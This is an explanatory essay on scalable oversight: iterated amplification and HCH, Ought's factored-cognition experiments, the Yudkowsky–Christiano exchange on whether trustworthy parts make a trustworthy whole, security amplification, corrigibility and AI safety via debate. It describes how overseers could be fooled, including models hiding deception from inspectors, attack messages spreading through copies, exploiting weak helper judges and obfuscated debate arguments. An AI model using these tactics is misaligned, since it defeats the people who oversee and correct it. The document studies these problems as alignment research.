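Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing tasks. In one, the model was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to find where a given item would be after up to 63 uses of the rule. The others were to find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, to add up the values of a function over all inputs that matched a pattern, to find the shortest path through a network, and to trace a point in a branching structure back to its root.

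In the rearrangement task, for example, H finds an item's position after 20 steps by asking where it will be after ten, then asking where an item starting from there will be after ten more. Each of those questions is split in the same way, with one extra step looked up when the number is odd. It takes at most five halvings to reach single steps. The second question depends on the answer to the first, so the copies have to work one after the other.

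The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples, because splitting a question is much simpler to learn than solving it.

In all of these tests, the researchers replaced the human, H, with a short program that already contained the right way to split each task. They acknowledged that the results provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world problems.

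Accuracy also fell slightly with depth, because an answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below. The loss could be serious in a larger tree. Suppose each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, and any mistake spoils the final answer. Two levels contain 11 people and give the right answer 90% of the time. Three levels contain 111 people and are right 33% of the time, and four levels contain 1,111 people and are right about once in 70,000 attempts. A deep tree therefore has to spend much of its effort catching mistakes, and copies that share a blind spot will miss the mistakes it causes.

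### A tree ten levels deep

A reader of paulfchristiano's post asked what HCH could do with limited resources, for example if each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the next level, with ten levels in total. That tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion. Together they would do roughly three million years of thinking, 30,000 times as much as OpenAI's agents put into the Navier–Stokes problem.

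How long the tree takes depends on whether people need the answer to one question before they can ask the next. If everyone can ask all ten questions at once, the longest chain runs through one person on each level and takes ten days. At s = 1,000 that is 14 minutes, though a billion copies have to run at the same time on the bottom level. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, only one copy can work at a time, and the tree takes the full three million years, or about 3,000 years at s = 1,000.

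Most real inquiries probably fall somewhere between, with a batch of questions followed by others that the first answers suggest. If everyone asks their questions in m batches, a tree of n levels takes

T(n) = 1 + m × T(n − 1)

days, where T(1) = 1 because the bottom level has nobody to ask.

| Batches of questions per person | Time at human speed | Time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all at once) | 10 days | 14 minutes |
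| 2 | 2.8 years | 25 hours |
| 3 | 81 years | 30 days |
| 5 | 6,700 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 (one at a time) | 3 million years | 3,000 years |

One round of follow-up questions at every level makes the work take about a hundred times longer, even though the number of people and questions stays the same. The finished distilled model avoids most of this delay because it answers without running the tree.

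Christiano guessed that, if the copies could use pointers, such a tree was "in the ballpark" of being able to go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, depending on the person. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at different levels would do with their days. Christiano did not answer in that discussion.

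The person at the top, like the copies below, has only one day. Three million years of physics would have to be reduced to ten answers that someone who did not know calculus that morning could use by evening. Pointers would let people pass on equations they do not understand, but they would then have to trust the copies below them, or ask more copies to check the equations and trust those.

### Ten minutes per programmer

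Ought ran experiments with people to test whether reasoning can be divided into short, separate pieces, an idea it called factored cognition. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans described an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and working code. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to another who had not seen the problem before.

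The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relay averaged 72 minutes per problem, so its success rate looks poor, although the players were spread unevenly and only 25 problems attracted more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

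One chain of 41 players made substantial progress but never solved its problem, because no player could use a ten-minute turn to find the one faulty line of code in a program of that size. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player did best when an earlier player had left a job that could be finished without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

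A commenter explained the ten-minute limit by pointing out that developers who want to train a program on human behaviour can collect many ten-minute samples but very few ten-year ones. The relay was only a loose test of HCH, because its players worked in a line and could all see the whole problem, while a copy in HCH sees only its own question.

Mosaic came closer to HCH because it arranged questions in a tree. In practice, though, participants could spend much of their effort on subquestions that revealed little about whether the work could be divided. Ought (2018) therefore added "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets, who answered those subquestions directly and left the more interesting ones to everyone else. This reduced the effort experiments took, but a tree with oracles no longer consists only of people who think briefly and know little.

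### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) later tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

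The analysis covers 49 of these arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the group accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right on 69% of the claims. This suggests people can sometimes find the weak step in a bad argument without knowing what the whole argument is for.

The result is fragile. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and under three other settings the accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. One level of argument gave 65% accuracy, and Ought couldn't tell whether the second level made a real difference. This matters for HCH because it needs accuracy to improve, or at least stay level, as the tree gets deeper.

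Some of the mistakes came from dividing the argument at all. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through the review, and no short quotation could carry them. Ought described such cases in terms of probability. A claim S may look more than 60% likely given a quotation q, and less than 10% likely given q together with the full text t:

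P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Under an intermediate setting, the group accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges overlooked that essential evidence was missing. Ought suggested deeper trees, better training and written rebuttals in place of bare quotations, but had not tried them. The researcher Wei Dai later commented under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai found the results inconclusive and, unable to find a newer update, asked whether they were the last.

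### Do hard problems come apart?

The problem of choosing where to live divides well among several copies. One can compare rents, another count the trains, a third read the crime figures, and a fourth combine their reports. Critics of factored cognition accept that many problems can be divided like this, but they object that some cannot, and that a scheme for answering hard questions in general will eventually have to solve one of those.

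The evidence comes mostly from ordinary companies. Ten engineers can design a better camera than any one of them could, but they spend much of their time explaining things to one another, and end up knowing a good deal about each other's work. This shared knowledge matters because the cheapest way to fix a blurred picture may be to change the software. The team can miss that fix if the lens engineers know nothing about the software and the software engineers never hear about the blur. Replacing the ten engineers with a hundred who each work a tenth as long would probably ruin the project.

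A group can always match its best member by letting that member do the whole job. HCH can't do this, because every copy must stop after a short time. So the success of large research teams, whose members may work on one problem for years, is only weak evidence that HCH would succeed. OpenAI's ten thousand agents are also only weak evidence, because each did a large amount of connected work on Navier–Stokes, about 13 million tokens on average.

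Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons why copies should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no careers or rival interests, so nobody has to manage office politics. They can work one after another when a task can't be split into parallel parts. The division of work also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their answers, and the next round starts from a better model.

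The last of these is the strongest, because it lowers the standard from beating a good expert to beating the current model. But it has to hold in every round. If the group reaches a question it can't usefully divide, its answer will be no better than the model's own, and training will stop making progress on that question. Hubinger suggests this could happen if hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

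Shared goals remove only some of the problems of working together in a company. A helpful engineer who wants a lighter camera still has to find out what problems the change would cause for colleagues, who may not know until they try it. A copy has the same difficulty when it must describe a subquestion before knowing which details will matter.

Since each new copy starts with what its predecessors knew, developers can give every copy a good procedure, an advantage that Ought's volunteers lacked. Most of the relay players had little practice, and some invented useful habits as they played, such as marking which notes were worth reading. With better procedures, they might have solved many more problems, but the experiments did not show this. Both the relay and the film reviews suggest that missing context is the main drawback of short turns.

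### Amplified oversight

Later researchers applied the idea more narrowly. In the original plan, the person and the copies produce the answers that the model learns. In amplified oversight, the model being trained produces an answer or action by its own methods, and a person judges it with help from AI. That AI might look for faults in a bridge design, for instance, or explain the parts that the person cannot follow. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is a related way of helping the person.

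Hubinger's 2020 overview already combined training and oversight. The model learns to imitate a person working with its earlier version, and the same pair periodically inspects the new model for deception or dangerous behaviour, using tools that show what is happening inside it. The inspectors are always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate, but the model may still overtake them if it finds a more compact way of doing the same work. Even a weaker model might hide its intentions, because deceiving an inspector may be easier than detecting deception.

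Some researchers test this kind of oversight by "sandwiching", in which a non-expert works with a model that knows more about the subject. The researchers then compare the result with answers that experts can confirm. Unlike the 2018 tests, these experiments involve real people and ordinary language, and nobody has to divide the problem into small pieces.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), puts amplified oversight first among its measures against misalignment. It uses "misalignment" to mean an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. Developers would improve their ability to judge the model, use those judgments to guide its training, and work out which situations the judgments need to cover. The plan doesn't rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems, because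 supervision gets harder as the gap between human and AI abilities widens, especially at machine scale and speed.

Shah and colleagues also note that models with only human-level abilities could cause the same problem if enough copies ran fast enough. In case oversight fails to produce a trustworthy model, the plan includes monitoring and limits on access, like those a company would use for an employee who might be working against it.

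## Whether trustworthy members make a trustworthy whole

Ought's volunteers meant well, and their mistakes could at worst waste time. HCH and amplification would give such a group much more power, in the hope that a group of trustworthy people stays trustworthy when it can do far more than any one of them. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that trustworthy members don't guarantee a trustworthy group, even if every copy is perfect. The published version includes Christiano's replies, and the argument continued in the comments.

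### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, sitting in a room full of written instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the instructions to copy out the right symbols, and passes back fluent answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky instead concluded that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, and that the man then has no say in what the room does. If the room orders dinner, for example, his taste in food doesn't affect the order.

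Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large group of small helpers would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps fair.

Yudkowsky argues that people's good intentions can guide only what they understand. Suppose good people operate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. Their goodness has no effect on the program they run. Letting them break the rules when their conscience objects would not help, because they can't tell which symbols serve a bad purpose.

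Christiano accepted the logical point that trustworthy members don't guarantee a trustworthy group, but this doesn't show that such groups usually go wrong. One commenter observed that ordinary companies achieve things no single employee could and misbehave only moderately, perhaps because their executives have a rough idea of everything going on. The person at the top of a ten-level HCH tree would have a much rougher idea of what was happening below them.

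### One day to invent an algorithm

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a group could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. The workers in this challenge start out knowing arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, when they must stop permanently.

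He picked Hessian-free optimization because no everyday comparison explains it well enough. Thinking about acceleration can give people some idea of a second derivative. But he didn't think any metaphor would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design, or that such a person would be likely to invent one that did.

So either some worker comes to understand the method, which takes more than a day, or the workers carry out steps of a computation that handles the method for them. In the second case, the workers, whom a commenter called "human transistors", are running an AI they don't understand, and they still face the original problem of making an AI safe.

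The same commenter thought the length of each worker's life was decisive. Scientists with a week each could spend a day or two learning what their predecessors had found and still have time to add to it. Ten minutes each would be too short for that, so the knowledge would have to be spread over many people who each held a fragment. Christiano thought a group might be able to reason with knowledge spread out like this. One person could hold one condition that a theory must satisfy and another person a second, while others reasoned about "the theory that satisfies both". He asked what a scientist could do with a whole theory in one head that a group could not do with its pieces.

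### Where misalignment comes from

Christiano based his argument on what causes misalignment, not on a claim that good parts add up to a good whole. He replied that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens", but results from specific optimization pressures inside a system. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in ways that add capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimization together, which would put the plan "back to square one".

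One critic answered that the pressure is always present, since even ordinary employees have different interests from their employers. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove the pressure and had never claimed to have done so. He added that employees have evolved to pursue their own ends. He was still struggling with three pressures. People in the group may optimize deliberately to stay competitive, and may be unable to steer the result. Ideas that are good at spreading may take over. A person may also turn malicious, at random or in particular situations.

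Yudkowsky also objected that the group has no outside standard to correct it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could improve by playing because the rules determine who won. A group of people has only its own opinion of whether its answers are getting better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

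Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if some essential task depends on reasoning that the members cannot follow, even by checking it piece by piece, and such reasoning is likely to go wrong when nobody follows it. Christiano's holds only if people can divide the important tasks into steps that they can both carry out and check for harmful optimization. His scheme might still be safe if a few tasks cannot be divided this way, but only if the copies recognise those tasks and refuse them. The group would then be less capable than a rival that took the risk of attempting them.

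Christiano believed that experiments could settle this. In 2018 he expected to see, within a year or two, good demonstrations that people can divide such tasks without becoming human transistors. He ruled out testing Yudkowsky's own example because machine learning was then nowhere near developing new algorithms. When a reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, he reported reasonable progress on some physics questions, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimization, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped.

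### Five patients and four clerks

A small example helps show what each side has right. Suppose an emergency department with one doctor asks four clerks to find the order of patients that gives the shortest average wait. Four patients have sprained ankles and need ten minutes each. The fifth is having a heart attack and needs an hour.

The first clerk reads the medical notes and passes on only the treatment times: 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. The second writes out the five possible orders, which differ only in where the long appointment comes. The third calculates the average wait for each order, and the fourth picks the lowest.

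| Place of the heart attack patient | Waits in order, in minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60 |
| Second | 0, 10, 70, 80, 90 | 50 |
| Third | 0, 10, 20, 80, 90 | 40 |
| Fourth | 0, 10, 20, 30, 90 | 30 |
| Last | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 |

The clerks put the heart attack patient last, with a 40-minute wait. None of them broke a rule, and any of them would have objected if they had seen the diagnosis next to the schedule. Permission to disobey would not have helped the last three clerks, because they saw only numbers. The example illustrates Yudkowsky's point on a small scale.

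But the example also has the kind of cause Christiano was looking for. If the clerks had put the patients in random order, the heart attack patient would have come last one time in five. The fourth clerk's rule made that outcome certain. Choosing the best of five options takes only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of optimization pressure, and that was enough to cause harm because the score left out urgency and the division of work hid it. The first clerk could have prevented the harm by adding the word "urgent", but would have had to know that it would matter to the fourth clerk.

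Alex Zhu describes a similar failure in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In his example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents turns this into the goal of increasing views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, reaches the target by counting every view three times. Zhu writes that adding capability without introducing such behaviour is still an open problem.

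### Searches that nobody can judge

The fourth clerk had five options to compare, but a group working on a hard problem might generate millions of candidate solutions and keep the one its members rate most highly. The members could do this without knowing how to work out a solution themselves, as long as they could recognise one.

The members' rating has to be reliable for every candidate in the search. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is harmful but so convincing that the members rate it above all the honest ones. In a search of 100 candidates, the chance that one appears is about 0.1%. In a search of a million, the group should expect about ten and will almost certainly choose one of them, even though the members are just as careful. Yudkowsky expected the same result if something much smarter than the workers learned to maximize their approval, because people "are not secure systems".

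Many safety schemes use helper AI systems to train or check a main system, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that these schemes fail if the main system can exploit weaknesses in the helpers. The paper rates the main system's ability to do this as high in imitative amplification and medium in ordinary imitation learning. Such exploitation threatens any plan to replace the human judges with imitations of them.

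Christiano hoped to make the judging much more thorough than the search. Thousands of copies could examine a candidate's parts, instead of one person rating it. This approach depends on whether people can safely divide the work of judging, which might be easier than dividing the work of inventing. For example, a committee that couldn't design a bridge might still be able to check each calculation in the design.

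Another danger is that copies might rely on explanations that predict well for reasons nobody understands, such as a long mechanical procedure for forecasting the economy. The procedure could contain an inner optimizer, a part that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Christiano argued that such a part would have to do some reasoning about how to subvert the group, and that copies could look for this reasoning without first understanding the whole procedure. The searches needed to follow the reasoning should be easier than the search that produced it, so the checking would not be circular. This is plausible if harmful reasoning comes in recognisable pieces, but that assumption is close to the premise in dispute.

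### A message that spreads

Harm can also start with one copy and spread. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes two ways a normally cooperative person might fail. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of copies can protect itself against such accidents by voting. If there are three copies and their urges are independent, the chance that two of them have the urge on the same day is about three in a trillion.

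The other kind of failure is an "attack", a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. If the argument persuades one copy, showing it to ten copies will produce ten saboteurs.

In an HCH tree, a persuaded copy can send the argument up to the copy that asked the question. Consider the tree of ten levels in which everyone asks ten questions, and suppose that a reader who gets the argument from below passes it on with probability r. If cₙ is the chance that a copy n levels from the bottom passes it on, then

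cₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − r × cₙ)¹⁰

The argument has to get past nine readers to go from a single copy at the bottom to the person at the top, and at r = 0.5 it succeeds one time in 512. But there are a billion copies at the bottom. If one in a million comes up with the argument, about a thousand copies send it upwards, and the chance that it takes over the person at the top is about 82%. Each reader hears from ten others, so a rare message becomes rarer at each level only if r is below one in ten.

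The formula treats the readers' reactions as independent. Copies of one person with similar questions would probably react alike, so r might be close to 0 or 1 for a given message. At r = 1, the message is the self-repeating answer that worried a reader of paulfchristiano's post on HCH, who called it a "universal answer". That reader also suggested a subtler version, in which HCH becomes irrationally convinced that God exists but can't communicate a proof.

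In a tree where every chain of questions ends, such an answer can't be its own source, because somebody has to write it first. But the original question might contain it, or a search for persuasive reports might find it. It could also develop gradually, without anyone intending harm, if copies repeat the more persuasive versions of an idea more often.

### Showing each copy less

Christiano's defence was to show each copy too little information to contain an attack. In a method he called meta-execution, copies use pointers to work on a question that none of them reads in full. He called the general problem "security amplification", which means combining cooperative people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

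The argument needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagined choosing questions at random by a mixture of harmless methods. If μ(Q) is the probability of choosing question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about ten bits (log₂ 1,000). Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the level below which questions are too simple to divide further. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can keep splitting any dangerous question until every piece is too simple to be an attack. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on a person. Groups made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

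Splitting a question doesn't automatically make it simpler. Christiano's random procedure spends half its time choosing an earlier question and then one of that question's N subquestions. For a subquestion Q′ that arises from several larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, this gives

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Questions about a bridge, a ship or an office tower could all lead to the subquestion "What does steel cost?", so if enough questions lead to it, it is more common than any one of them. The subquestion is simpler than the original question as long as the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. With N = 16, that share is 1/32, so each split has to discard about five bits of information about the original question.

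The failure in the emergency department also came from discarding information. A copy that can tell less about the purpose of its question is harder to attack, but it also has more trouble noticing when that purpose is bad.

Christiano estimated that one tester writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten testers would produce two million. He guessed that deliberate attempts would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random choice, which would make the ten testers' yearly work worth between 20 million and two billion random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between those limits attacks would appear, and he was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one.

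The restriction also removes some human abilities. A translator who is never allowed to see a whole sentence will translate badly, and after enough rounds the group might only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this loss if the group could still learn to use outside experts safely. He described the restricted person as someone who can answer only the billion most common questions. A large enough table of answers could replace such a person, so the person's character would matter only by affecting those answers. Whether the group could be trusted would depend mostly on the procedure that combines them.

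### Running any program

That procedure can carry out complex computations even though each question is simple. For example, a copy might be told, "If both slips have a 1, write 0; otherwise write 1." Engineers call this operation NAND and can build any digital circuit from it. Any plausible limit on the complexity of questions would allow one this easy. If the copies can also store results behind pointers and look them up later, a group of them can run any program, given enough time and memory.

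An attacker's input might lead the copies to carry out a hidden program step by step, with each step harmless on its own. The input wouldn't need to corrupt a person who read it. Attackers do something similar to ordinary computers when they chain together fragments of legitimate code already on the machine.

A restricted group could avoid this vulnerability by never treating its input as instructions, but a group that answers general questions will sometimes have to follow a recipe or work out what a piece of code does. A copy that sees only two slips also can't tell whether they belong to a bridge calculation or to a plan for deceiving the operators. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

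### Willingness to be corrected

Some errors will get through any such defence, so Christiano also wanted the group to be corrigible, meaning that it would help people find and fix those errors. His *Corrigibility* (2017) defines a corrigible AI as one that helps people work out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. A corrigible fourth clerk would ask whether anything besides the average wait mattered before issuing the schedule.

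Corrigibility might survive small errors. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would want the mistake corrected. Christiano compares trying to copy human values exactly to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path.

Zhu accepts that a request delegated through a chain of a hundred well-meaning assistants would normally end up badly distorted. Suppose each assistant adds one unit of error. Without correction, the total after a hundred assistants is 100 units. If each assistant first removes half the error it inherits, the total never exceeds two units. If each one instead exaggerates the inherited error by 5%, the total passes 2,600. Corrigibility should lead assistants to remove some of the error they inherit, but nobody has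 measured how much real assistants would remove.

The case that trustworthy members make a trustworthy whole rests mainly on two intuitions that Zhu attributes to Christiano. One is that corrigibility has a simple core that an AI can learn easily, and the other is that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole plan if these intuitions were wrong. He also accepts that learned corrigibility can't protect a system from failures of reliability. For example, a sufficiently persuasive message could make a copy stop wanting correction.

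A group may not stay corrigible even if every member does. In Christiano's example, a person asks the group two innocent questions. The first is "What does the user want?", and the group answers with a description of the user's values. The second is which action is best according to that description. The copies who answer the second question will pursue the description as well as they can, including any mistakes in it, and the procedure gives the user no chance to object.

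Christiano thought the group could probably control the spread of harmful ideas by applying his protections to whole groups as well as to individuals. He was less confident about preventing accidental optimization, as in the two questions, because the person has to recognise which combinations of harmless steps are dangerous. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might already manage this, but he realistically expected it to go well only if researchers made progress on the theory. The person whom the developers copy would therefore need both good character and an understanding of harmful optimization that researchers did not yet have.

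## Using fast copies to check one another

Copies that only help one another have no particular reason to look for one another's mistakes. Debate, a method Christiano also worked on, gives them a reason, because two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge and only one can win.

Debate suits fast copies because the judge's time stays fixed while the copies' time grows. Suppose two copies running at s = 1,000 each make three 100-word statements. A judge who reads 250 words a minute takes about two and a half minutes to read the exchange, and each copy has 40 subjective hours in that time. The judge cannot follow all that thinking, so the debaters have to reduce it to 600 words that settle the question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the fewest bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly. In theory, this number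 can be very small even for complex questions.

### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said more that was true and useful.
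5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes each debater better at winning.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of arguing against Bali, she would have lost, because Bob had already found a better answer than her first.

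A debate can be short because it follows only the line of argument that the debaters expect to decide the matter, whereas friends planning a holiday would also compare beaches and prices. An amateur who could never find the best move in a game of Go can still watch two professionals play and count the score at the end. Once the debaters are trained, the operators can take a debater's opening answer without holding a debate.

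This approach relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues began testing it with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two programs debated which digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal pixels to a neural network that acted as the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Accuracy with debaters fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start.

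### Why a weak judge might settle hard questions

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A large sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid is easy even when filling it in is hard.

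Suppose the judge, H, can do only polynomial-time work. A judge who answers alone can handle problems in P, and one who checks a single AI's solution can handle problems in NP. A second AI that attacks the solution takes the judge further. Alice now wins on question q if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Each further statement adds another of these symbols and extends debate to problems believed to be harder. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves is one such problem.

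Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 169. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 95 below 500 and 74 above. The true count above 500 is 73, so Bob points to that half and asks her to split it again. After about ten halvings they reach a single number that Alice has counted wrongly, and the judge tests it. The same method would settle the count for all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in about 1,000 halvings, although nobody could test that many numbers one by one.

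Bob wins only because he knows the correct count for every range. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who makes no mistakes at the end. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise AI systems that solve such problems.

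Debate is also harder to use when outcomes depend on chance. Two debaters can settle what a computer simulation would show after a million steps by halving the sequence, as with the primes, but only if each step has one correct outcome. A debater who predicts a hundred heads in a row can defend each toss as ordinary. Irving and colleagues had no natural way to rule this out, which matters for copies asked to forecast the results of a long plan.

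### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of the debate game with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters soon found ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater, which is easy to do with an AI, when it made the statement. The opponent could question this copy later, and it would not know which part of the argument had since come under attack.

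Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests can prove that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose Alice insists that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she must be wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

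If only one range contains a factor, Bob has one chance in ten of picking it. Alice then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, Bob's chance of having picked the right range every time is one in a million, so the judge will almost certainly check a true claim. Alice can also copy Bob's complaint by saying that his proof that the test works has a mistake she can't locate.

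Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool anyone, since a judge could see that checking the proof is much easier than searching for factors. The physics questions they used were more worrying, because for all of them they could construct dishonest arguments that they saw no way to tell apart from honest ones. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

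Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. In one, the judge sometimes had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search at random for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

More speed does not solve this. If Bob can only search at random, running him ten times faster lets him search one level deeper, and Alice can add another level in a few sentences. Using copies of one model as the debaters does not help either. Copies are evenly matched, as the game requires, but if one can't find a flaw, the other usually can't either.

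### Making the honest side affordable

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras tackled the problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. One debater has to write out the whole argument, in steps a person could judge, before the other attacks it, so the first can't hide a mistake by refusing to go into detail. To defend a computer program, for example, the first debater would have to document how and why every part of it works.

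This assumes that Alice can produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's reasoning was short. For instance, a doctor might recognise a rare disease in a minute but need a month to justify every part of that judgment to someone with no medical training.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that avoids writing everything out and gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At each level, she earns points if Bob's new estimates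 disagree with his previous one in the direction she named. A person judges the claim at the bottom.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates imply that her argument fails as a whole. To score, Alice must show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, but the subclaim she picks will probably be true, in which case his estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he will be off by about one point.

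The same tactic could let Bob defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support a drug, and the question is whether a majority do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which is a quarter of them, so ρ = 4. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one bad study is enough, and ρ = 50. A mathematical proof is also fragile in this sense, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to computer proof checkers.

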